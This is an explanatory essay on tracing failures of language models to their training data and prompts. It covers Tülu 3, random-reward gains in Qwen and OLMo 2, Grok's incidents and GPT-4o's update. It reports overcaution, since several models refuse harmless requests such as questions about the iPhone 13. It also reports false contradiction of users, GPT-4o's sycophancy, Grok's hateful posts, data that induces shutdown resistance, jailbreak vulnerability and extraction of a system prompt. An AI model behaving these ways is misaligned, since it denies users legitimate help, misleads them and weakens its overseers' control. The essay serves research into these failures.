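The training data supports the formal-language case well. SURF found that Tülu 3 writes unrequested code when a prompt uses elaborate words, and TURF's count for "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" was 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single dataset of coding problems, Evol CodeAlpaca, so people who use the word in this data usually do want code. That dataset supplies only 11% of the prompts, which makes "elucidate" roughly 40 times as common per prompt there as in the rest of the data.

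A very small amount of data can also have a visible effect. Ai2's staff wrote 24 questions and answers about Tülu 3's identity and repeated each one ten times. Murray and colleagues count 220 of these examples among the 940,000, or about one in 4,300. These examples were enough to make the model sometimes claim that Ai2 had also made other companies' models. TURF's count of 212 looks low only because there were so few examples to find.

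Another published detail may help explain this failure. Lambert and colleagues removed existing responses that contained information about AI models or their developers, so Tülu 3 probably saw few examples in which the right answer was a company other than Ai2. This is a guess, but anyone could test it by adding such examples and retraining the model.

Tülu 3 also makes more mistakes on mathematics problems when LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use to typeset formulas, is added to them. The dataset NuminaMath-TIR makes up 6.8% of the training mix. About 23% of its prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets, and 65% of its responses use sympy, a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 has no access to Python, so when it imitates these responses it can invent the tool's results. The researchers took problems from another mathematics dataset and added LaTeX without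 changing their meaning. Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented results were often wrong. The habit of using sympy persisted through a later stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

An outsider could have partly explained this failure from Ai2's list of datasets, since TIR stands for "tool-integrated reasoning", but would have needed the data itself to see the connection with LaTeX.

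Layout can also change the model's behaviour. In some of Tülu 3's training examples, the task is to extract information from a text and answer yes or no. These examples use phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:". The team rewrote 1,500 logic questions from BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests, in this style, without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter on average, often just one word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, from a different developer, changed very little on the same questions, so the restyled questions were probably no harder and the drop probably came from Tülu 3's training. This should worry anyone who compares models by benchmark scores, because part of a score may depend on whether the test's layout resembles a training set.

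Some causes are much easier to find. Tülu 3 refuses harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a keyword search turns up several training examples where the response is a refusal to give technical details of that phone. Other training examples have bad responses. In one, a parent wants to get a child interested in reading, and the response is a story entitled "Alex's Literary Adventure". The trained model responds to questions like this with fiction about 8% of the time.

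### True inventions that Tülu 3 denies

So far these are mostly correlations between the training data and the model's behaviour. In two cases the team also changed the data and retrained the model.

In the simpler case, Tülu 3 has a harmless habit of ending its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The pattern appears in more than 100,000 training examples, and 93% of the responses to problems with parts numbered 1 and 2 contain the phrase. The researchers trained models on different numbers of these examples, some with the phrase and some with it removed. Models fine-tuned without the phrase never used it, and how often the others used it depended on the balance of examples with and without it. This rules out Llama 3.1's pretraining as the source.

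In the other case, Tülu 3 makes false statements. One of its training datasets, CoCoNot, has 10,983 prompts that teach the model when not to go along with a request. About 250 of them falsely credit someone with an invention, such as by asking when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses deny the claim. Tülu 3 learned to deny true claims phrased the same way. When someone asks "When did Benjamin Franklin invent the lightning rod?", it replies that he did not.

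Murray and colleagues trained a series of models, varying how many examples rejected a false invention and how many correctly answered a question about a true one. They measured how often each model denied true inventions. Removing the rejections reduced the error, and so did keeping them and adding true examples for balance. All the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims. Correcting the error therefore did little harm to the behaviour Ai2 wanted, and the 250 examples may not have been necessary.

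In further runs, the team left out the rest of CoCoNot. This lowered the models' general tendency to contradict the user, so the invention questions caused only part of the problem.

This is close to an ideal test of cause. The error varied with the number of examples across a series of models, so a lucky random seed is an unlikely explanation. Lambert and colleagues had credited prompts like those in CoCoNot with making their models less likely to refuse safe requests. Both findings can be true, and a developer who measured only refusals would have seen an improvement and could have missed the problem.

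Outsiders can afford this kind of experiment. Ai2 fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Tülu 3 in six hours on 32 processors. At the hourly rate implied by Ai2's estimate for Olmo 3, one such run costs under $400.

### The same faults in Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok

The team also ran SURF on six closed models, all recent when the paper came out in February 2026. For each model and fault, they report what share of the 75 prompts from the search produced a real violation:

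| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Contradicting a user who is right | Analysis that ignores the user's distress or other needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
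| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the models. The prompt descriptions that SURF combined came from Tülu 3's training data, which probably made Tülu 3's faults the easiest to find. A score of 0% also doesn't prove that a model lacks a fault. GPT-5.1 scores 0% for unneeded code, yet the paper shows it writing a Python program in response to a few lines about what to do in different weather.

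Murray and colleagues examined one failure of a closed model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in great detail. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", it replied: "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." It rejected most small sums, but not those where the two numbers were equal or one was double the other. The researchers then tried dozens of wordings, 20 times each. Haiku said no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Does 2+5=7?", but never to "Isn't 2+5=7?" or "Is two+five=seven?". The researchers found no clear pattern in the wording.

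Someone with this information can predict quite well which sums Haiku will reject, but still not know why. The lightning rod case suggests that Haiku's training data may include many examples of correcting false claims and too few of confirming true ones. An outsider could test that hypothesis on Tülu 3 in an afternoon, but not on Haiku, because outsiders can't search its training data or remove examples from it. Three of the six researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Haiku, but the team traces only Tülu 3's failures to training data.

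Companies can do this work on their own models. According to *Where do LLM values come from*, Anthropic found that certain datasets had caused Claude to make up information from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions that a dataset about business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model, and used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8. Outsiders can't check these conclusions.

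Anthropic does publish Claude's system prompts, so researchers could test their effect. SURF normally tests a model without a system prompt. When the researchers added the published prompts, failure rates fell substantially, though not to zero. An outsider who finds a fault through the API may therefore not see it in the app, even though both use the same weights.

### Stages that TURF did not search

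TURF covered only the supervised fine-tuning data, but the failures came from the finished Tülu 3, which had also gone through preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Murray and colleagues followed several habits through these later stages. Some became stronger, some became weaker, and few disappeared, but they found no rule that would predict how a given habit would change. Their retrained models also did not go through the full reinforcement learning stage. The 250 invention questions clearly cause the error in a fine-tuned model, but it is less certain how much of the error in the finished Tülu 3 comes from them.

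Preference data can also cause failures. In Ai2's published scores, a possible sign of this is that Tülu 3's average on six safety tests fell between fine-tuning and the end of preference tuning, from 93.1 to 87.2 in the smallest model and from 94.4 to 89.0 in the middle one. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) examined what models might learn from Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3. They used a model's internal activity to find concepts that are significantly more common in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, and found that training on Dolci made models easier to jailbreak. *Predictive data debugging*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, apparently describes the same research and reports a similar loss of robustness from Tülu 3's preference data.

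In related work, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies an Olmo 2 model that began during preference tuning to comply with certain harmful requests it had earlier refused. Retraining without the examples that the method flagged significantly reduced this behaviour. So outsiders can find and remove the causes of at least some failures that arise in preference tuning.

A harder limit is that Meta has not published Llama 3.1's pretraining data. The verbal habit in mathematics can't have come from pretraining, since it disappeared when the fine-tuning examples were removed. For most of the other failures, nobody has ruled out that Llama 3.1 already had some tendency that fine-tuning strengthened. All the tests also used single questions, and in one experiment, adding almost any earlier conversation made Tülu 3 less likely to deny true claims about inventions. Tülu 3 may therefore have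 quite different faults in longer conversations.

### Later tests

Nobody seems to have independently repeated the tracing of Tülu 3's failures. The nearest thing to a challenge is Rosser and Lee's work on Olmo 3. They used SURF to help choose which behaviours to study, and mostly failed to remove those behaviours by filtering the fine-tuning data.

The two results are probably compatible. Rosser and Lee chose general habits, such as presenting both sides of an issue, which a model can pick up from almost any assistant's writing. Tülu 3's failures are peculiar and depend on a particular cue, so fewer other examples could have taught them. Refusal, the one behaviour Rosser and Lee could filter out, is also fairly similar to denying a user's claim. The starting points differ too, since Olmo 3's mid-training data already include Tülu 3's data. Filtering worked somewhat better when Rosser and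 Lee started from a checkpoint before mid-training.

Ye and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty, which is that even experts may struggle to predict what behaviour a dataset will cause by reading it. They used software to find 6,575 small datasets, of about 150 examples each, that look like ordinary training data but cause an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. They then showed some of these to machine-learning researchers and asked which of eight behaviours each dataset would cause. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50% because many datasets cause several behaviours. A leading language model scored 86%, but much of its success came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which most of the datasets caused.

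Ye and colleagues searched for surprising data using a very small model, and some of the effects did not recur when they trained again. Datasets this misleading may rarely arise by accident, but they would be a problem for TURF, which begins by looking for training responses that resemble the bad answer. One of the datasets consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. TURF would probably find no apologies in that data.

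## The dispute over why random rewards improved Qwen models

Murray and colleagues could trace Tülu 3's failures because Ai2 had published the fine-tuning examples. In 2025, researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored much higher on a mathematics test after they trained it with rewards assigned at random. Alibaba has not published the model's training data, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

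### Rewards from an answer checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term that comes from *Tülu 3*, is the kind in which a program checks the final answers, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A popular training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt *i* has reward rᵢ, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}$$

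where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that problem. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. Training makes every token in the attempts with positive advantages slightly more probable, and every token in the others slightly less.

If a coin flip decides each reward, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 are as likely as 0, 1, 1, 1, which give the opposite advantages. Each possible update to the weights is therefore as likely as its opposite, and the average update is zero. You would expect the model to change at random without getting better at mathematics.

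### A gain of 21.4 points

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's score by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Rewarding the model for matching a wrong answer raised its score by 24.1 points.

Other models mostly didn't respond in this way. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on faulty answer checkers, reports that Llama and OLMo 2 improved little or got worse, and that even Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Of the 46 training studies in the survey, 44 used a Qwen model. If Qwen improves whatever the reward, a higher Qwen score is poor evidence that a new training method works.

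Some of the 21.4-point gain may reflect a low starting score. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that random rewards helped Qwen but not Llama. They also found that Qwen scored much lower before training when they used Alibaba's official chat format. Much of the apparent gain only brought the model up to the score it had without that format before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in several popular papers, including the one that reported the 21.4-point gain, against official results. They found that most of the papers had reported them too low.

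Shao's team later found a "spurious prompt" that improved the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt (*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*). If changing the prompt can raise the score nearly as much as training on random rewards, the training probably taught the model very little mathematics. This doesn't explain how random rewards could bring out an ability the model already had.

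### A bias in the training algorithm

Shao and colleagues suspect that random rewards improved Qwen models because of clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much a single round of training can change the model. At the usual setting, GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% above its value at the start of the round, and stops lowering it once it is 20% below.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token starts with a probability of 0.85, which gives it an upper limit of 1.02 and a lower limit of 0.68. No probability can exceed 1, so GRPO never stops the upward pushes, but it does stop the downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.68. The pushes no longer cancel, and on average the token becomes more probable. A token that starts at 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so the pushes still roughly cancel. Random rewards with clipping should therefore make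 a model do more of what it already does confidently.

One such habit in Qwen is "code reasoning", working through a problem in Python-like code without running it. Qwen did this in 65% of its answers before training with spurious rewards and in more than 90% afterwards. Its answers are more often correct when it reasons this way, so doing so more often could raise its score without any new skill. Tülu 3 had a similar habit of imitating the Python tool sympy, but this made it less accurate. Whether amplifying such a habit helps evidently depends on the model's earlier training.

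There is decent experimental evidence that the training algorithm caused the gains. *Spurious Rewards* reports that random rewards no longer reliably improved performance when the team switched clipping off. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with RLOO and REBEL, which follow the reward more directly, and random rewards left its performance unchanged. They attribute the gains to shortcuts in methods like GRPO, but these include normalisation as well as clipping, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

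Chen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They accept that clipping makes a model more confident under random rewards, but find that this alone does not improve its answers. In their experiments, accuracy could rise whether the model became more confident or less so. They also consider the bias from clipping too small to provide a useful signal.

### Test questions in the training data

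Wu and colleagues think the model had seen the test. Without the training data they couldn't look, so they checked for signs of memorisation. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem and counted how often it completed the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
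| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-7B was given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and correctly continued "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", then gave the right answer, 7. Nobody could deduce the end of that question from its beginning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the partly shown MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The drop to zero on the two newest tests makes mathematical ability or skill at guessing how questions end an unlikely explanation. Chen and colleagues point out that Alibaba acknowledged, in its technical report on the model, possible contamination from MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from.

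Contamination is therefore almost certain, but it is less clear that it caused the gain. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen's performance on them. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. They conclude that random rewards only help Qwen retrieve answers it has memorised.

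That conclusion is slightly too strong. Wu and colleagues use clipping to explain how random rewards could retrieve a memorised answer, so their explanation includes Shao and colleagues' explanation. A memorised answer already has a high probability, and clipping raises it further. In the ten-step arithmetic problems, a typical token starts at a probability of about 0.5, where clipping has almost no effect. So random rewards should fail on these problems whether Qwen's confidence elsewhere comes from memorised answers or from a well-practised method. The problems are also long strings of random calculations, quite unlike competition problems. A better test would use new problems that Qwen already solves confidently.

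### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the model's strength matters most. Random rewards mislead a model when they reward wrong answers. If seven of a model's eight attempts are right, a coin flip can reward at most one wrong attempt, but if only one is right, it can reward up to seven. Random rewards should therefore harm a strong model less, and Chen and colleagues argue that this makes it more likely to improve. They also report gains in models other than Qwen, which contamination of Qwen's data can't explain.

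This account is better at explaining why strong models withstand random rewards than why they improve. Reduced damage alone wouldn't raise accuracy, so the gain must have another cause. Wu and colleagues object that if a model's strength were enough, random rewards should also have improved Qwen's accuracy on their new arithmetic problems, where it did better than Llama.

By this point, researchers had a plausible mechanism, strong evidence of contamination and an argument about model strength, but Qwen's training history was undisclosed. They could compare Qwen with Llama, although the two differ in almost every way.

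### Two OLMo 2 checkpoints and the same coin flips

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, made a much closer comparison between two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. The checkpoints have the same design and size, and Ai2 has published the data the model was trained on between the two.

Each checkpoint wrote four responses to each of 500 arithmetic word problems, and the team assigned rewards by coin flip. They then trained both checkpoints on each set of responses, with the same rewards, and tested them on 200 other problems. They repeated this 16 times.

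| Responses from | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Mean gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average with either set of responses. Chen and colleagues' argument can't explain this difference, because both checkpoints learned from the same wrong answers with the same rewards. Clipping can't explain it either, because this experiment didn't use it. Something about the checkpoint itself must affect what it learns from random rewards.

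Individual runs varied widely around these averages, however. When the mid-training checkpoint learned from the other checkpoint's responses, its final scores ranged from 1.5% to 80%. Three of the 16 runs gained more than ten points, and six ended at 5% or below. Without the best run, the mean gain would fall from 4.5 points to about 0.4. All this variation arose after pretraining, so it adds to the differences between pretraining runs that van der Wal and colleagues measured.

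Mao and colleagues planned six statistical tests in advance, and only one result remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. In that test, the mid-training checkpoint's score moved further, up or down, with the pretraining checkpoint's responses. The evidence that the mid-training checkpoint changes more is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves more.

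The scoring is another problem, because some models answered the question and then made up and answered another, so the scoring program could pick up the wrong number. When the team ignored everything after the new question, the order of the starting scores reversed, with the pretraining checkpoint at 41.5% and the mid-training checkpoint at 14.5%. After training, the pretraining checkpoint averaged 28.8% or 21.2% and the mid-training checkpoint 38.4% or 39.3%, depending on whose responses they learned from.

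Under this second rule, the checkpoint that improved had started out weaker, which counts against any explanation based on strength. Its average score after training was also slightly below the pretraining checkpoint's starting score. Perhaps the random rewards mostly undid a change in how the model presents its answers. Mao and colleagues caution that neither rule cleanly separates mathematical ability from presentation.

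### Results across OLMo 2's training

In a larger set of experiments, Mao and colleagues used the ordinary method, in which each checkpoint learns from its own new responses. None of the 200 random-reward runs that started from pretraining checkpoints ended with a score of at least 50%, compared with 15 of the 96 that started from mid-training checkpoints. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change in score ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. All 15 high scores fell below 50% when the team counted only answers in the format specified in the instructions.

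These experiments show that random rewards can produce large gains in OLMo 2, at least on some runs and on this kind of problem, so Shao and colleagues' negative result for the model does not hold in every setting. They also weaken the case for clipping as a complete explanation, because in an earlier batch of 55 runs, clipping never took effect, yet one run with random rewards improved from 16% to 85.5%. Clipping may still contribute to the gains in Qwen.

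A checkpoint's score before reward training was a poor guide to what it could learn. Two pretraining checkpoints both scored 3.5%, but after training with correct rewards, the earlier one reached 8.5% at best and the later one reached 55%. An outsider with only the finished model could not have made this comparison.

### Training on random tokens

In one experiment, Mao and colleagues took a checkpoint from the end of mid-training, which scored 20.5%, and trained it on prompts in which random tokens replaced the maths questions. One version kept the surrounding instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, while the other made the whole prompt random. Both versions used coin-flip rewards, and the team ran each 32 times.

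With the instruction, the best run reached 68.5%, although training had included no real questions and the rewards carried no information. But the average fell to 17.5%, because eight runs ended at 5% or below and only four gained more than ten points. Without the instruction, every run finished between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction seems to make the model produce something like mathematical work, which random rewards can then strengthen or ruin. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the instruction's effect, because the fully random prompts also left out digits and words such as "answer".

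The result was similar for Qwen2.5-7B, with eight runs of each version. Its final scores ranged from 0% to 91.5% with the instruction and from 43% to 51% without it. The team generated the test problems from templates, so Qwen is very unlikely to have memorised their answers. Memorisation may well explain much of the gain on MATH-500, but it can't easily explain a gain on these problems. The results don't really contradict those of Wu and colleagues, who found no *reliable* gain on new problems, since half of these eight runs failed to gain ten points.

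### What Qwen's training data would settle

If Alibaba published its training data, anyone with a searchable index could check whether the 500 test problems were in it. They could count the copies and see whether solutions came with them and how many of those solutions used Python. Developers rarely report this overlap, so researchers have to infer it from experiments like Wu and colleagues' tests with partial prompts.

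The data would also help researchers design better tests. To rule out contamination in their experiments, Chen and colleagues chose problems from datasets that aren't among the sources Alibaba lists for the model. They "believe" there is no overlap, but a list of sources can't confirm this, since the same problem may appear on many web pages. Searching the training data could settle most of the doubt, although it would miss translated or reworded problems.

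A search would not show how much of the 21.4-point gain depends on those copies. Measuring that would take retraining. A search also would not explain why random rewards strengthen one habit and not another. The researchers chose the problems, wrote the code and generated the random rewards themselves, so they already had complete information about the reinforcement learning, but they still disagree about how it works.

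OLMo 2 shows that publishing everything doesn't guarantee an agreed explanation either. Because Ai2 released the mid-training data, Mao and colleagues know that it includes arithmetic problems much like those in the test. But the overall mix of data and the learning rate also changed at that stage, so they can't tell which change made the model respond to random rewards. They explain the results by "reachability", meaning how far a model can improve from its current state with a given kind of training. Reachability is useful to measure, but as an explanation it comes close to restating the result. They acknowledge that the training may only have made the model more reliable at producing answers it could already give.

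In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi still considered the cause of these gains an open question. An obvious next step is to repeat the first 5 billion tokens of OLMo 2's mid-training without the arithmetic problems, then try random rewards again. Ai2's release lets outsiders run that experiment at modest cost, but only Alibaba could run the equivalent on Qwen.

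## Published prompts and incident reports from Grok and ChatGPT

The researchers who disagree about Qwen can run the same model as often as they like, but when a popular chatbot misbehaves, the company usually changes it within days and outsiders can no longer test the faulty version. They have only the answers that people saved, any prompts the company has published, and the company's own explanation. In six incidents from 2025 and 2026, outsiders could sometimes use this evidence to rule out a cause, but they could rarely confirm one.

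### Grok and South Africa

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of Musk's social network, X, can bring it into a conversation by mentioning its name. For several hours on 14 May 2025, its replies on other subjects included claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, which is a far-right conspiracy theory. People had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, or what a baseball player earned, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Grok then stopped making these claims, and many of the replies were deleted.

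Late the next day, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt that directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person or quote the modification. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on "every prompt change", IT-Online reported.

The altered prompt doesn't seem to be among the versions xAI published. *Manipulation of the system prompt*, an article from the German news site heise, found mostly technical instructions in those versions and no evidence of political influence. The only wording in circulation came from Grok. When the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci asked it what had happened, it produced an instruction to treat white genocide as real and to mention it even in answer to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement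 Grok and the age of adversarial AI* and DeepLearning.AI's *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* both warn that chatbots make things up. Grok's answer to Tufekci also conflicted with its answer to CNBC, which was that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea.

A prompt change is still the most likely cause, because the replies began and ended abruptly and editing the prompt is the quickest way to change a chatbot's output. But altering the model's internal activity could produce similar behaviour. Platformer compares the incident with Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic found and amplified the internal activity that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Asked how to spend $10, that model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. An outsider who saw only the answers could easily have blamed the prompt.

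The missing text could help explain why, on 15 May, Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis killed six million Jews, on the grounds that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". xAI blamed the same unauthorised change. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts of South Africa may have affected answers about the Holocaust too. Anyone with access to Grok could test this if they had the altered prompt. It would also help to know when xAI removed it, because the South Africa replies had stopped on 14 May.

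The Decoder also found evidence that xAI controls Grok by means other than its prompt. In February 2025, the prompt briefly told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed a new employee and reversed the change. It said the prompt was the same as before, but in tests that April, Grok's answers about the two men were still milder than they had originally been. Further training could explain the difference, and a public archive of prompts wouldn't show that training. xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked the company to disclose such controls too.

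### Instructions missing from GitHub

The published prompts had their first serious test around the 4 July weekend, when xAI added two instructions to the public version. One was to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, and the other was not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Users soon complained that Grok's answers had moved to the right. On 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, blamed the new instructions. Prompt disclosure is supposed to work this way, with an outsider comparing two versions and connecting the difference to a change in behaviour.

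That same day, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic comments on X. It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). Willison, in his blog posts tagged "grok", gave the new public instructions as his "best guess" at the root of the problem. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) also connected the "politically incorrect" line to Grok's posts.

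On 12 July, xAI blamed different instructions. The web page *groks instructies* reproduces its statement. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other software had begun adding a set of old instructions to the ones the bot normally received. xAI's staff ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find which lines were responsible, and blamed three:

- a line telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
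- a line telling it to understand the tone of a post and reflect that tone in its reply
- a line telling it to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging

Under these instructions, a user who wrote something hateful was likely to get a hateful reply. The lines were active for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off. Willison searched the history of the public prompts and found that the first of the three lines had never appeared in them.

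If xAI is right, people who read the public prompts carefully blamed the wrong lines. The public record contained a change that looked suspicious and fitted the timing, and readers had no way to know that the bot was also receiving other instructions. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article appeared almost nine hours after those hidden instructions took effect, so the instructions may have influenced some of the answers people were complaining about, which casts some doubt on Hansen's explanation too.

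Willison recommended that xAI update the GitHub archive automatically, because the company was doing it by hand. Automatic updates would help with ordinary changes but might not have caught this one, since separate software added the old instructions later. To reliably catch such cases, xAI would have to publish the complete text that reaches the model. The archive is still public on the company's GitHub account, now named SpaceXAI.

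xAI's statement comes closer to a causal explanation than anything it published in May. It lists all the added instructions, identifies the harmful ones and mentions the right kind of experiment. But xAI gave no results, so nobody outside the company knows how often Grok produced hate speech with and without each line. Outsiders could try a rough version by giving a Grok model the same instructions and some extremist posts, though they wouldn't have the bot's other software.

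Even a successful test might not identify the whole cause. xAI stressed that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, had already objected that a small change to the prompt doesn't turn other companies' models into Nazis. Deleting the three lines may have been enough to stop the posts, but different training might also have prevented them. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes Musk's first explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds more like a trait of the model. Bicking didn't offer a comparison, but someone could make one by giving the same instructions and posts to several companies' models.

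### Searching for Elon Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 in the same week. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, paid for an account and reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and requested a one-word answer. The visible log showed a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and Grok answered "Israel". Another user asked the same question and got a search for Grok's own earlier statements, followed by the answer "Palestine".

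Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and its search tool's instructions. Neither included an instruction to consult Musk, which would have been the simplest explanation. The system prompt did include an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. He also tried a rewording suggested by another user, asking whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support. Grok then ran five searches and produced a long answer with a table of arguments. Willison guessed that Grok looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner.

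Four days later, xAI gave almost the same explanation. It added an instruction to the prompt that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI had promised "a fix to the underlying model" in a comment in an earlier revision of the prompt, so xAI, too, thought the problem lay at least partly in the model.

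Willison's investigation worked better than the guesses about the antisemitic posts, mainly because he could repeat the behaviour, vary the question and watch the searches. The prompt helped by ruling out the obvious cause. Still, a prompt obtained by asking the chatbot is not entirely reliable. When a user seemed to have extracted the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, Willison warned that the model might have found ordinary Grok 4's prompt through a web search and repeated it.

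Nobody has published an explanation of why training produced a model that looks up its owner's opinions. xAI had released neither a system card nor details of the training data, though even these might not have explained a related fault in Grok 4. When people asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the previous week's scandal and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". That answer came from a web page that probably didn't exist when xAI trained the model.

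### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

Outsiders could see the flattery, but they knew very little about the update. OpenAI hadn't announced the change in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the flattery to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it published a much longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

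OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weight of each signal affects what the model learns. The April update made several changes, including to how the model used memories of earlier conversations. It also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

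An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately could cause trouble together. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can reply honestly or with flattery. The main reward gives the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on the ratings, the total is

$$\text{reward} = (1 - w) \times \text{main} + w \times \text{ratings}$$

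Now suppose two separate changes each move 20% of the weight from the main reward to the ratings:

| Weight on the ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (before) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% (either change alone) | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 40% (both changes) | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the honest one only when both changes are made, and training then makes the flattering reply more likely. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would see no problem. OpenAI hasn't published its real signals or weights, and its other changes may have worked quite differently.

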